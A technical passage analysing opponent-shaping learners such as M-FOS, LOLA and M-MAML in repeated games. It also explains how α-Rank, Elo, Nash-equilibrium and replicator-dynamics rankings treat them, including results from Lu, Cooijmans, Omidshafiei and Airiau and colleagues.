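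So an evaluator should check whether the opponent can adapt during the test, not just whether its weights are fixed. The argument against frozen opponents applies fully to the memory-one policies in Lu and colleagues' experiments, but much less to a model that can use a long history to change how it plays.

### How M-FOS keeps a learner off balance

Once tit-for-tat has made the naive learner cooperative, M-FOS alternates between extortion and defection. This scores higher than extortion alone, partly because of how extortion works.

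For the payoffs used here, the formulas of Press and Dyson give the following scores when the partner cooperates fully with an extortioner:

extortioner: −(χ + 2)/(2χ + 1), partner: −2 + 3/(2χ + 1).

As the extortion factor χ grows, the extortioner's score approaches −0.5 and the partner's approaches −2. A fixed extortioner would need a factor of about 75 to match M-FOS's average score of −0.51. Its partner would then gain only 0.02 a round by switching from full defection to full cooperation, which would give a naive learner very little incentive to cooperate.

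M-FOS can avoid this by alternating between offering a reasonable reward for cooperation in one episode and exploiting that cooperation in the next. The naive learner has taken only one gradient step by then, so it may still be cooperating in most rounds.

In an invented example, M-FOS extorts with χ = 3 in the first episode and the learner cooperates throughout. M-FOS earns −0.71 and the learner −1.57. In the next episode, M-FOS always defects while the learner cooperates in 80% of rounds. M-FOS earns −0.40 and the learner −2.80. Over the two episodes, M-FOS averages about −0.56 and the learner −2.19, close to the results Lu and colleagues report. M-FOS must return to extortion before the learner stops cooperating, or it will have to start again.

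No single policy in this cycle would have the same effect if M-FOS stuck to it. A learner that fully adapts to the extortionate policy earns more than −2, and one that fully adapts to constant defection earns exactly −2. The learner falls below −2 because M-FOS changes policy before the learner has adapted to the previous one.

M-FOS can't surprise the look-ahead best responder by changing course, so this opponent helps to separate the two sources of profit. If M-FOS's −0.71 came from exact extortion with a factor of about 3, the opponent earned about −1.57. That division is unfair, but the opponent still does better than a naive learner playing a copy of itself.

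By the same calculation, the naive learner earns about 0.57 less than this opponent, although M-FOS gains only 0.20 more from it. The loss relative to self-play therefore comes from additional exploitation of a slow learner, not from extortion.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019), a theoretical paper, shows why a player can gain so much by changing strategy during a match. It considers a mean-based learner, which favours whichever action has the best average record so far. In one example, the other player's best fixed strategy is to choose Top and Bottom with equal probability, which earns an average of 0. Playing Top for the first half of the match and Bottom for the second half earns an average of almost 1. The player uses each action equally often in both cases, but in the second case the learner responds to an out-of-date record.

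*Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) notes that a player facing any no-regret learner can secure the Stackelberg value, which is the most a player can earn by committing to a fixed strategy against an opponent who best responds. In some games, a player who changes strategy over time earns more than this against a mean-based learner, and the extra amount grows in proportion to the length of the match. These results concern the player's gain, and whether the learner loses as a result depends on the game.

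### Matching pennies as a cleaner test

Since extortion is impossible in matching pennies, the game shows how much M-FOS can gain just by staying ahead of its opponent's learning.

M-FOS earned 0.20 a round from the naive learner and 0.19 from LOLA, which means it won roughly 60% of the rounds, and each partner lost what M-FOS gained. The naive learner moves towards the side of the coin that would have done better against M-FOS's current policy. M-FOS then changes its policy to exploit that move, so the learner keeps cycling without catching up. When LOLA played the naive learner, it approached the equilibrium and earned only 0.02 a round.

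A frozen opponent would again give a misleading result. If it tossed a fair coin every round, every learner would average zero against it. If it favoured heads, any competent learner could beat it, even one that could not influence an opponent that was still adapting.

Lu and colleagues also report a payoff of 0.22 against M-MAML, but that figure isn't usable because Cooijmans and colleagues found that M-MAML had trained in one role and was tested in the other. The roles in matching pennies have opposite goals, so a policy that is good in one is equally bad in the other.

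The matching pennies result is better established than the naive learner's loss in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooijmans and colleagues trained 30 M-FOS models with Lu and colleagues' code and settings. The next table compares the naive learner's payoffs against those models with its payoffs in the original experiment.

| Game | With M-FOS, original | Self-play, original | Effect, original | With M-FOS, rerun | Self-play, rerun | Effect, rerun |
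|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −2.14 | −1.98 | −0.16 | −2.02 | −1.99 | −0.03 |
| Matching pennies | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.01 | −0.21 |
| Chicken | −1.03 | 0.00 | −1.03 | −1.03 | −0.05 | −0.98 |

The −2.02 payoff has a standard error of 0.06, so the rerun gives no clear evidence that M-FOS leaves a naive learner worse off in the prisoner's dilemma than another naive learner would. Cooijmans and colleagues nevertheless cite this payoff as a sign that M-FOS exploits the learner's dynamics. Matching pennies supports that conclusion much better, because the learner's loss of about 0.20 is far larger than the standard error.

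M-FOS still earned −0.56 against the naive learner in the rerun. The prisoner's dilemma is a poor game for detecting harm to naive learners, because two of them playing each other already score only slightly above the payoff each could guarantee itself. In chicken, where two naive learners do reasonably well together, facing M-FOS instead lowers a naive learner's payoff by about a point a round in both experiments.

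### A high rank says little about harm

The main table shows the better of M-FOS's results with PPO and with the genetic algorithm, but its effect on partners looks very different when the two results are reported separately. The effects below are again relative to self-play.

| Partner | M-FOS, PPO | Partner, PPO | Effect, PPO | M-FOS, genetic algorithm | Partner, genetic algorithm | Effect, genetic algorithm |
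|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL | −0.51 | −2.14 | −0.16 | −0.75 | −1.69 | +0.29 |
| LOLA | −1.03 | −1.02 | +0.07 | −0.73 | −2.09 | −1.00 |
| M-MAML | −0.84 | −1.52 | −0.35 | −0.67 | −1.86 | −0.69 |

When trained with PPO, M-FOS slightly harms the naive learner and leaves LOLA a little better off than LOLA would be against a copy of itself. When trained with the genetic algorithm, it helps the naive learner and lowers LOLA's score by a full point a round. One could therefore describe M-FOS as harmful or helpful to either partner, depending on which optimiser had been more successful.

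For all three opponents, the version that was better for M-FOS was worse for the partner. Lu and colleagues selected versions by M-FOS's own payoff, so they also happened to select the more harmful one each time. The main table fairly reports the best they could achieve for M-FOS, but the harm it shows came from more than one training method.

M-FOS's rank does not show this difference. With only the PPO results, M-FOS is still dominant, and its uniform score falls only from −0.73 to −0.85. But the average loss it causes its three partners drops from 0.62 to 0.15, and LOLA's payoff rises from −2.09 to −1.02. The rerun by Cooijmans and colleagues supports the PPO result, with LOLA earning −1.02 with M-FOS and −1.04 with a copy of itself. The evidence of severe harm to LOLA therefore comes only from the genetic algorithm results.

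The ranking of the other learners doesn't predict harm to their partners any better. The naive learner has the lowest uniform score of the four, yet LOLA and M-MAML do slightly worse with it than with copies of themselves. M-MAML ranks second and benefits all three of its partners.

Garcia Segura and colleagues' results support the same point across games. Their shaper earned 3.96 in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, a game in which both players do best by hunting a stag together but a lone stag hunter gets nothing useful. Its partner earned 0.10 in the prisoner's dilemma and 3.96 in the stag hunt. When they gave the shaper, but not its partner, a larger reward for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the partner's payoff rose from the baseline of 1.00 to 2.86. A shaper can thus greatly benefit its partner when its own interests favour doing so.

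### Would partners switch to another learner?

This harm might not last, because a partner who is losing out has a reason to switch algorithms. In the main table, a player whose naive learner faces M-FOS could raise its payoff from −2.14 to −1.01 by using M-FOS as well. Both players would then cooperate almost fully, and the exploitation would end.

Switching to a less demanding algorithm would gain the partner much less, 0.05 for LOLA and 0.28 for M-MAML. Against the PPO version of M-FOS, switching to LOLA would gain 1.12, but M-FOS trains separately for each opponent and might find a better response after more training. A partner may therefore need an equally capable shaper to escape, and training one takes computing time and access to the opponent.

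The partner's user would also have to notice the problem, but a payoff of −2.02 looks normal to someone whose naive learner usually earns −1.99. If M-FOS used only extortion, the naive learner would earn more than it does with a copy of itself, so its user would have no reason to prefer another naive partner, even though M-FOS was taking most of the gain.

A partner could also hold out for better terms, as Press and Dyson suggest, but only against an extortioner that might relent.

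People seem willing to tolerate extortion in some circumstances. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments that paired human subjects with computer players. Once the subjects had time to learn, they cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones. When the sessions were long enough and the subjects knew they were playing a computer, extortion earned more than generosity. More than half of the extortionate programs eventually averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. The subjects couldn't choose whom they played, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done if they could have left.

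Other studies suggest that people's resistance to extortion depends on the circumstances. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that unbending strategies can foster fairness and cooperation. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* finds that extortioners are harder to discipline when being more competitive earns an extra reward.

The strongest support for the reply comes from experiments in which both sides can extort. Weis and colleagues took two agents that had learned to extort an adapting opponent and trained them against each other. Their attempts to influence each other made both agents more cooperative, first within a game and then over the course of training. The team also found that agents could learn to cooperate from scratch if they trained partly against other learning agents and partly against a varied set of fixed policies.

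However, that outcome depended on the training conditions. When the agents trained only with each other, or were told which opponent they faced, they ended up defecting. M-FOS also needed a special training schedule to cooperate with itself. So two users who both switch to learners that can exploit others can't assume those learners will cooperate.

A partner could also protect itself by not learning at all. M-MAML starts close to tit-for-tat but then follows its own gradient, and M-FOS steers it to a score of −1.86. Against a player who sticks to tit-for-tat, M-FOS could do no better than cooperate, which would give both players −1. Even if M-FOS always defected, it would exploit the tit-for-tat player only on the first move, and that player would average −2.04. This defence is available because tit-for-tat is already known to work well in the prisoner's dilemma. In a game where the user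 doesn't know a good policy in advance, the partner would have to learn to find one.

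## How does α-Rank rank learning algorithms?

M-FOS is the best choice against every opponent in Lu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, so it easily ranks first. The learners are much harder to rank in their results for chicken. Each entry below is the row learner's average payoff, and M-FOS starts from random policies.

| | Against NL | Against LOLA | Against M-MAML | Against M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
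| NL | 0.00 | −0.97 | −0.27 | −1.03 |
| LOLA | 0.94 | −85.96 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| M-MAML | 0.27 | −0.42 | −0.15 | −1.08 |
| M-FOS | 0.97 | −0.94 | 0.86 | −0.01 |

The best reply to M-FOS is LOLA, the best reply to LOLA is M-MAML, and the best reply to M-MAML is M-FOS. Lu and colleagues explain that after a single update against most random policies, LOLA drives straight with high probability, which leaves M-FOS to swerve. M-MAML loses less because its learned starting policy can influence LOLA before that first update. No two learners are best replies to each other, so the meta-game has no equilibrium without randomisation.

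*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) ranks strategies without requiring an equilibrium. It models populations of players who copy more successful strategies, and scores each strategy by the share of time the populations spend on it.

### Populations that copy success

The general version of α-Rank has one population for each player in the meta-game, so a two-player table of learners needs two populations. These could be, for example, buyers and sellers who all leave their bargaining to learning algorithms. Each population has m members (50 in Omidshafiei and colleagues' examples), and normally every member of a population uses the same learner.

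Occasionally, one member switches at random to another learner. This member is called a mutant. From then on, the process repeatedly picks two members of that population and lets the first copy the second. If the first uses learner σ and the second uses learner τ, the probability of copying is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(f(τ) − f(σ)))).

Here f is a learner's fitness, its payoff against the learner the other population is using. The parameter α sets the strength of selection. If α is 0, members copy with probability ½ regardless of fitness. If α is very large, they almost always copy a better learner and almost never a worse one.

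Omidshafiei and colleagues assume that mutations are so rare that a mutant's learner either takes over its population or dies out before the next mutation in either population. At most one population is therefore mixed at any time, and its members all face the same opposing learner.

Suppose that the mutant's learner τ has an advantage of Δ = f(τ) − f(σ) over the learner σ that everyone else in its population uses. Whenever the number of mutants changes, it is e^(αΔ) times as likely to rise by one as to fall by one, however many mutants there are. The number of mutants therefore behaves like the winnings of a gambler who bets one coin at a time at constant odds, and stops on going broke or holding all m coins. The probability that one mutant takes over, called the fixation probability, is

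ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ)),

or 1/m if Δ is 0.

Suppose both populations use M-FOS to play chicken, and one member switches to LOLA. LOLA earns 0.87 against M-FOS, while M-FOS earns −0.01, so Δ is 0.88. With 50 members, LOLA takes over with probability 0.02 when α is 0, about 0.09 when α is 0.1, 0.59 when α is 1, and more than 0.999 when α is 10. M-FOS has almost no chance of taking back over from LOLA once α reaches 1.

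The whole ranking takes five steps:

1. Estimate the payoff table.
2. List every profile, meaning every way of assigning one learner to each population. Four learners and two populations give 16 profiles.
3. Calculate the probability of moving from each profile to each other profile after one mutation. If the two profiles differ in one population, this is ηρ, where η is 1 divided by the number of possible mutations. In the chicken table, either population can switch to three other learners, so η is 1/6. If both populations would have to change at once, the probability is zero. Whatever probability remains is the chance of staying put. Together, these numbers form the transition matrix C.
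4. Find the stationary distribution π, the set of shares that one more step of the process leaves unchanged (πᵀC = πᵀ). It gives the long-run share of time that the populations spend in each profile.
5. Repeat with larger and larger values of α until the ranking stops changing, then rank the profiles by their shares.

With any finite α, even a harmful mutant has some chance of taking over. The populations can therefore move from any profile to any other, which guarantees exactly one stationary distribution. With several populations, Omidshafiei and colleagues rank whole profiles. To score a single learner, one can add up the shares of all the profiles in which a given population uses it.

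Whether a value of α is large depends on the scale of the payoffs, because doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling α. The documentation for the α-Rank implementation in OpenSpiel, an open-source library of games and learning tools, recommends trying a range of α values when the bounds on the payoffs are unknown.

### When selection is very strong

As α grows, the fixation probability approaches 1 for every learner that does better against the current opponent and 0 for every learner that does worse, regardless of the size of the difference. The populations then move at random over what Omidshafiei and colleagues call the response graph. Each profile is a point on this graph, and an arrow leads from one profile to another if a single population can make the switch without lowering its payoff.

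The populations eventually enter a group of profiles that they can't leave, though they can get from any profile in the group to any other. A random walk within such a group is a Markov–Conley chain. If the group contains only one profile, neither side can gain by switching, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium. If it contains several, the populations keep moving among them forever.

The "Conley" in Markov–Conley chains refers to Charles Conley, whose theorem divides the states of any dynamical system into those that keep recurring, if tiny disturbances are allowed, and those that the system leaves for good. Omidshafiei and colleagues wanted to find the recurring states of the replicator dynamics, a standard model in which strategies grow according to their relative success. Because those states can be very hard to describe, the researchers use Markov–Conley chains as a rough substitute that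 is easy to compute. They prove that a recurring set of states contains at least one Markov–Conley chain if the set is stable and the system can't drift from it into another recurring set.

A game may have several of these chains, just as it may have several equilibria. Omidshafiei and colleagues say that α-Rank avoids the problem of choosing between equilibria because its stationary distribution is unique. However, the distribution is unique only because harmful switches occasionally happen, so the choice between chains depends on how likely those switches are.

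In one example of a stag hunt, two players earn 4 each if they hunt stag together, a player who hunts hare always earns 1, and a player who hunts stag alone earns 0. The players are in equilibrium when both hunt stag or both hunt hare. A player who switches alone loses 3 in the stag equilibrium but only 1 in the hare equilibrium. If α is large but finite, the populations are therefore far more likely to leave the hare equilibrium than the stag equilibrium, and they spend almost all of their time hunting stag.

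*Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* explains that one can also make α infinite and slightly alter the transition matrix so that every profile remains reachable. If the alteration gives every harmful switch the same small probability, the two equilibria of this stag hunt are equally hard to leave, so the process spends half its time in each. Two programs could therefore give quite different α-Rank scores for the same table. This can't happen with the chicken table, which has only one Markov–Conley chain.

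### Ranking the four learners in chicken

If both populations begin with M-FOS and selection is very strong, either can improve only by switching to LOLA, which raises its payoff from −0.01 to 0.87. Once one population switches, the other earns −0.94 with M-FOS and can improve only by switching to M-MAML, which earns −0.42. Against M-MAML, the first population earns 0.40 with LOLA but would earn 0.86 with M-FOS, so it returns to M-FOS. The second population now earns −1.08 with M-MAML. Any of the other three learners would do better, and it is equally likely to switch to each.

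The populations keep moving indefinitely among nine of the 16 profiles. The next table shows the share of time they spend with each pair of learners, counting both orders together. The third column shows how many of the six possible mutations would benefit the population that switches.

| Pair of learners | Share of time | Improving mutations | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA and M-FOS | 12/33 | 1 | 0.87, −0.94 |
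| LOLA and M-MAML | 12/33 | 1 | 0.40, −0.42 |
| M-FOS and M-MAML | 4/33 | 3 | 0.86, −1.08 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | 3/33 | 2 | −0.01, −0.01 |
| M-FOS and NL | 2/33 | 2 | 0.97, −1.03 |

The populations spend most of their time in pairings that are hard to improve on. When LOLA faces M-FOS, only one of the six possible mutations helps, so the pairing changes after six mutations on average. When M-FOS faces M-MAML, it changes after two on average.

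Summing the long-run weights of the profiles for each learner gives M-FOS and LOLA 12/33 each (about 36%), M-MAML 8/33 (24%) and the naive learner 1/33 (3%). The profile in which both populations use LOLA has zero weight, because a population facing LOLA would have to accept a payoff of −85.96 to adopt LOLA as well. If the process started at that profile, it would leave and never return.

The naive learner gets a share even though M-FOS earns more than it does against every opponent in the table, because α-Rank gives every better reply an equal chance, including those far from the best. For example, a population using M-MAML against M-FOS can switch to the naive learner, since this raises its payoff from −1.08 to −1.03.

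The naive learner's whole share depends on that difference of 0.05. If the two payoffs were swapped, its share would be zero, and the others would have 4/11, 4/11 and 3/11. Because the difference is small, the shares settle only when α is quite large. At α = 10, the switch from M-MAML to the naive learner succeeds only 39% of the time, compared with 99% at α = 100.

The cycle disappears if M-FOS can learn its starting policy. In that version of its match with LOLA, M-FOS gets 0.5 and LOLA gets −1.5. With these payoffs in the table, M-FOS is the best choice against every opponent, so both populations adopt it and it gets a score of 1. Lu and colleagues report results with a learned start only for the match with LOLA, so the amended table combines two versions of M-FOS. It still makes the comparison with M-MAML fairer in one respect, because M-MAML always learns its starting policy.

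### One population or two?

Both players in this meta-game choose from the same learners and have the same payoff table, so the game is symmetric. For symmetric games, Omidshafiei and colleagues also describe a version of α-Rank with a single population whose members play each other. OpenSpiel automatically uses this version when it detects that a two-player game is symmetric.

The two versions define fitness differently. Let U(i, j) again be what learner i earns against learner j. Suppose a mutant using learner τ appears among members who use σ.

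| Version | Fitness of the mutant | Fitness of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Two populations, the other one using s | U(τ, s) | U(σ, s) |
| One population | U(τ, σ) | U(σ, τ) |

With two populations, the comparison shows whether a player facing s would gain by switching from σ to τ, which is also the test that defines a Nash equilibrium. With one population, the two learners play each other, and the one with the higher payoff tends to spread.

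In a symmetric zero-sum game, the choice between the single-population and two-population versions makes little difference. If τ earns x against σ, then σ earns −x against τ, and σ averages 0 against a copy of itself. The single-population version compares x with −x. The two-population version, when both populations use σ, compares x with 0. Either way, τ spreads if x is positive. In other games, σ may earn any payoff against a copy of itself, and one comparison can favor τ while the other favors σ.

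The stag hunt shows this. A hare hunter earns 1 against a stag hunter, who earns 0, so in a single population the hare hunters take over completely. With two populations and a large, finite α, the stag hunters take over instead.

In chicken, LOLA outscores each of the other learners when they meet:

- LOLA earns 0.87 and M-FOS earns −0.94.
- LOLA earns 0.40 and M-MAML earns −0.42.
- LOLA earns 0.94 and the naive learner earns −0.97.

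In the single-population version, LOLA therefore gets a score of 1 and the other three algorithms get 0. If every member of the population played LOLA, their average payoff against each other would be −85.96, but this doesn't affect the ranking because the single-population version doesn't use self-play scores.

Omidshafiei and colleagues mention the alternative of calculating each member's fitness from the makeup of the whole population. They note that this may be a strong assumption, since every member would need information about how many others use each strategy. It would also change the result in chicken. In a population with 49 LOLA users and one M-FOS user, a LOLA user who played everyone else would average about −84, while the M-FOS user would average −0.94, so M-FOS would spread rapidly.

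The prisoner's dilemma table can also give conflicting results. With Lu and colleagues' best results for M-FOS, the one-population and two-population versions of α-Rank both give M-FOS a score of 1. With only the PPO results, M-FOS still scores 1 in the two-population version, but LOLA scores 1 in the one-population version because it earned −1.02 against M-FOS while M-FOS earned −1.03.

*Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* describes the single-population version as slightly different from the general one. That description is fair for the competitive games to which Omidshafiei and colleagues applied it, including Go, chess and simulated soccer, where one side's gain is essentially the other's loss, but it is misleading for chicken. If OpenSpiel uses the paper's formula, anyone who entered the chicken table and followed the documented steps would find LOLA ranked first with a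 perfect score. The two-population version seems better for tables of learners in games that aren't zero-sum, and anyone publishing α-Rank scores should say which version they used.

### Comparison with Elo and Nash equilibrium

Elo ratings give each player a single number and predict the result of a match from the difference between the players' numbers. This can't represent a cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, all three strategies would have the same rating, so Elo would predict an even contest between rock and paper, even though paper always wins. Omidshafiei and colleagues also note that adding copies of a weak player can inflate the rating of a player who beats it. Elo also requires wins and losses, so using it for chicken would mean counting whoever earned more as the winner. That would put LOLA first, for the same reason that the single-population version of α-Rank does.

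α-Rank handles cycles, but adding copies can affect its scores too. In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy gets a third of the time. If one adds a second, identical copy of rock and uses a single population with very strong selection, the two copies of rock get 2/5 between them, paper gets 2/5, and scissors falls to 1/5. A population using scissors now has two ways to improve instead of one, so it switches sooner. Someone who entered the same learner twice with nearly identical settings could change the scores of the others in a similar way.

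The next table compares four ways of ranking the learners in chicken. The uniform score is a learner's average over all four opponents, including itself. NE-regret uses the only symmetric equilibrium, in which each player chooses M-FOS with probability 99% and LOLA with probability 1%.

| Learner | Uniform score | NE-regret | α-Rank, two populations | α-Rank, one population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
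| M-FOS | 0.22 | 0 | 36% | 0% |
| LOLA | −20.94 | 0 | 36% | 100% |
| M-MAML | −0.35 | 1.05 | 24% | 0% |
| NL | −0.57 | 1.01 | 3% | 0% |

LOLA ranks first or joint first on three of the four scores. It ranks last by a wide margin on the uniform score, because its very poor result in self-play makes up a quarter of that score. At the equilibrium, players choose LOLA so rarely that it hardly ever plays against itself.

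M-MAML and the naive learner also swap ranks. M-MAML is useful mainly as a reply to LOLA, and the equilibrium contains almost no LOLA. Under α-Rank, most of the time one of the two populations is using LOLA, so the other often has a reason to adopt M-MAML.

The meta-game also has two asymmetric equilibria that mirror each other. In each, one player chooses M-FOS with probability 34% and M-MAML with probability 66%, while the other chooses M-FOS with probability 33% and LOLA with probability 67%. The first player averages −0.64 and the second 0.56. An analyst who used these equilibria would need a reason to give one player the better position. Omidshafiei and colleagues see this kind of choice as one of the main problems with rankings based on Nash equilibria.

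They also object that equilibria are hard to calculate. For games that aren't zero-sum, finding one is a PPAD-complete problem, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving such problems. The time α-Rank needs grows at most with the cube of the number of profiles, but that number grows quickly. Four players with four strategies each already have 256 profiles. With four learners and two players, a computer can do either calculation almost instantly, so speed is no reason to prefer α-Rank for tables like Lu and colleagues'.

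The methods also respond differently to the size of the payoffs. A mixed equilibrium depends on how much each player gains or loses. Replacing only LOLA's self-play payoff in chicken with the −1.64 from Cooijmans and colleagues' rerun moves the symmetric equilibrium from 99% M-FOS to 44%, with LOLA making up the rest. The α-Rank scores for two populations don't change, because they depend only on the order of the replies, and LOLA is still the worst reply to LOLA.

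Omidshafiei and colleagues give a similar example with a biased version of rock-paper-scissors. At the equilibrium, players choose rock with probability 1/16, paper with probability 5/8 and scissors with probability 5/16. With very strong selection, α-Rank gives each strategy 1/3, since each one can still completely displace another. At intermediate values of α, where the size of the payoffs matters, the population spends the most time on paper.

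Ignoring the size of payoff gains helps if the payoffs are only roughly right but their order is reliable. It is a drawback if some mistakes reduce the payoff far more than others. In chicken, α-Rank treats the gain of 0.05 from replacing M-MAML with the naive learner the same as the gain of about 85 from switching away from LOLA when the opponent uses LOLA.

Cycles do occur in larger tables. Omidshafiei and colleagues found many when they applied α-Rank to ten soccer-playing agents, with the process spending a share of its time on each of six agents. They also ranked 56 snapshots of AlphaZero from different stages of its chess training. The final snapshot came first, with a score of 0.39, but one taken after about 86% of the training ranked above three later ones. The highest-entropy equilibrium also gave weight mainly to later snapshots, though the two methods ranked some of them differently.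 Omidshafiei and colleagues describe the strategies in their meta-games as learning agents, but the snapshots had stopped learning. The arithmetic is the same in a co-learning table, but switching strategies there means replacing a whole learning rule.

### What an α-Rank score means for a learner

A learner's score is the share of time a population would spend using it if its members rarely tried something new and reliably copied whatever worked better against the current opponent. Once a learner with a score of 1 is established, another learner in the table would hardly ever displace it. A learner with a score near 0 may still appear occasionally, but the population would spend almost no time using it.

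A learner can have a high score and still earn little reward. M-FOS and LOLA have the same score in chicken, but LOLA's reward averages 0.64 over the time the populations spend on it, while M-FOS's averages −0.25. M-FOS spends half its time losing to LOLA, because its users keep it until one of them happens to try M-MAML.

The scores are also not advice about how often to choose each learner. Omidshafiei and colleagues call their method descriptive, in contrast to a Nash equilibrium, which prescribes what a rational player should do. If two players each picked a learner at random according to the two-population scores, both would pick LOLA about 13% of the time, and they would average about −11. The evolving populations avoid this because each one adjusts to what the other is using.

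The scores also don't measure harm to partners. With two populations, α-Rank compares what different learners earn against the same opponent, using entries within a column of the payoff table. Measuring harm requires comparing entries within a row, which show how the same partner's earnings change with its opponent.

Suppose M-FOS lowered the payoff of every learner paired with it, including another M-FOS, by 10 points. The entries in the M-FOS column would all fall by 10, but their order and every α-Rank score would stay the same. The equilibria and NE-regrets wouldn't change either, because a player facing M-FOS would lose the same 10 points whichever learner it chose.

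In the amended chicken table, where M-FOS learns its starting policy, LOLA earns −1.5 against M-FOS, but M-FOS would still score 1 if LOLA earned −0.02.

The single-population version rewards learners for harming their opponents. A learner that loses 1 point and makes its opponent lose 2 has the higher payoff of the two, so it spreads. Among learners that earn the same amount against a given opponent, the one that leaves that opponent with the lowest payoff is the most likely to replace it.

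## Which learning algorithms would spread through a population?

α-Rank assumes that a population nearly always uses a single learner. Replicator dynamics, an older and simpler model, describe a large population in which many learners are in use at once. If xⱼ is the share of the population using learner j, a user of learner i who meets partners at random earns on average

f(i) = Σⱼ xⱼ U(i, j),

and the share of learner i changes at the rate

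dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (f(i) − f̄),

where f̄ is the average payoff of the whole population. A learner that earns more than the average gains users and one that earns less loses them, faster the larger the difference.

### Why winning a match is not enough

Suppose a few users of learner A enter a population where everyone else uses learner B. Nearly every partner they meet uses B, so A spreads if U(A, B) is greater than U(B, B). Likewise, a few users of B can spread in a population of A users if U(B, A) is greater than U(A, A). Depending on these two comparisons, one learner takes over, the two coexist, or whichever starts with a large enough share wins.

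Neither comparison is between U(A, B) and U(B, A), the two scores from a match between A and B. A learner can therefore replace another in the population even if it loses every match between them.

In Lu and colleagues' results for chicken, LOLA outscores each of the other three learners when they meet, so the single-population version of α-Rank puts it first. Under replicator dynamics, however, LOLA levels off at about 1% of the population, and M-FOS makes up the other 99%. LOLA can enter a population of M-FOS users because it earns 0.87 against M-FOS, while M-FOS earns −0.01 against itself. But two LOLA users who meet average −85.96, which stops LOLA from spreading further.

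As with the two-population version of α-Rank, a learner gains nothing by lowering every partner's payoff equally. It benefits from lowering payoffs only if other learners lose more than copies of itself do.

### Bully in a changing population

Airiau, Saha and Sen (2007), in *Evolutionary Tournament-Based Comparison of Learning and Non-Learning Algorithms for Iterated Games*, simulated this kind of competition with nine algorithms. Five were simple or fixed rules: random moves, copying the opponent's last move, maximin (which protects against the worst case), playing a Nash equilibrium, and Bully. The other four respond to the opponent in more elaborate ways:

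- Best response (BR) plays the best reply to the opponent's last move.
- Fictitious play (FP) replies to the frequencies of all the opponent's past moves.
- Best response to fictitious play (BRFP) predicts what a fictitious player would do next and replies to that.
- Saby, which won a competition among students, estimates how the opponent reacts to Saby's own last move and replies to the expected reaction.

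The algorithms played all 57 distinct two-action games in which the players rank the four outcomes without ties and disagree about which is best. An outcome was worth between 1 and 4 points. Each pair played every game for 1,000 rounds in each role. The table shows the row algorithm's average score for five of the nine algorithms.

| | Against FP | Against Saby | Against BR | Against BRFP | Against Bully |
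|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP | 2.950 | 2.950 | 3.027 | 2.999 | 3.081 |
| Saby | 3.090 | 2.986 | 3.040 | 2.934 | 3.080 |
| BR | 3.016 | 2.995 | 2.901 | 2.919 | 3.081 |
| BRFP | 3.040 | 3.122 | 3.133 | 2.906 | 2.797 |
| Bully | 3.116 | 3.116 | 3.116 | 2.871 | 2.696 |

Bully outscored all eight of the other algorithms when it met them, but came only fifth in the round robin, which fictitious play won.

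Airiau and colleagues then simulated a population of 10,000 agents. To avoid replaying the games, they drew the agents' scores from the measured averages and variances. After each generation, agents could switch to an algorithm that had done better. In one version, an agent compared two others and tended to copy the better one. In another, agents copied algorithms in proportion to their scores. A third version combined the two methods.

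When all nine algorithms were present, with Bully, BRFP and Saby starting at 1% each, all three versions of selection led to about the same mixture of 58.1% BRFP, 21.8% fictitious play and 20.1% Saby. The versions differed only in speed. The combined version took about 200 generations, while copying in proportion to scores took more than 1,200.

At first, Bully spread about as fast as Saby. Its share then fell because Bully users increasingly met each other and fewer agents were using BR and fictitious play, which Bully exploits. As Bully declined, BRFP grew faster, because Bully was the only remaining algorithm that beat it.

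An algorithm can spread through a population even if it earns less than its rival when the two meet. On average, BRFP earns 2.797 against Bully, and Bully earns 2.871. But BRFP does better against Bully than a second Bully would, and better against a copy of itself than Bully does against BRFP. In a population with only these two algorithms, BRFP would therefore take over from any starting shares.

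Without BRFP, Bully survived alongside Saby and BR. Airiau and colleagues don't give the final shares, but their table implies about 70% Saby, 25% Bully and 5% BR. A stubborn algorithm can thus last as long as enough of its partners keep giving way.

Bully also came close to surviving in the full pool. Against the final mixture it would average 2.974, compared with 2.979 for the three survivors. When agents picked an algorithm at random 1% of the time, Bully kept a larger share than any other algorithm that would otherwise have disappeared. It might have survived with a slightly different set of games.

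The order in which algorithms disappear also matters. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Dynamics of strategy distribution in iterated games*, Airiau, Saha and Sen found that maximin did well at first by exploiting random players and players that copied the last move. The copiers had been the main obstacle to BR, which exploits maximin, so BR took over once maximin had eliminated them.

### A learner that loses to its partner but spreads

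*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that never earns more than a selfish partner but can completely replace selfish learning in a population, which is nearly the opposite of Bully's record.

Both of their learners use memory-one policies and improve them by trial and error. At each step, a learner considers changing one of its five probabilities by up to 0.1. A selfish learner accepts the change if it raises its own payoff. The alternative, fairness-mediated team learning (FMTL), has two goals. With probability ω it accepts the change only if it raises the players' total payoff, and otherwise only if it narrows the gap between their payoffs. The probability is

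ω = exp(−(π₁ − π₂)² / 2σ²),

where π₁ and π₂ are the two payoffs and σ is the learner's tolerance for inequality. With σ = 0.1, the learner pursues the total payoff all the time if the payoffs are equal, 61% of the time if they differ by 0.1, and only 1% of the time if they differ by 0.3.

In the main example, a prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Two selfish learners usually end up defecting, and only about 6% of pairs reach mutual cooperation. If one of the two uses FMTL, most pairs cooperate. Even when both start by always defecting, FMTL tries some cooperation because cooperating raises the players' total score. As its partner pulls ahead, FMTL gives more weight to fairness, which favours cooperating only when the partner does. Eventually the selfish learner also does better by cooperating.

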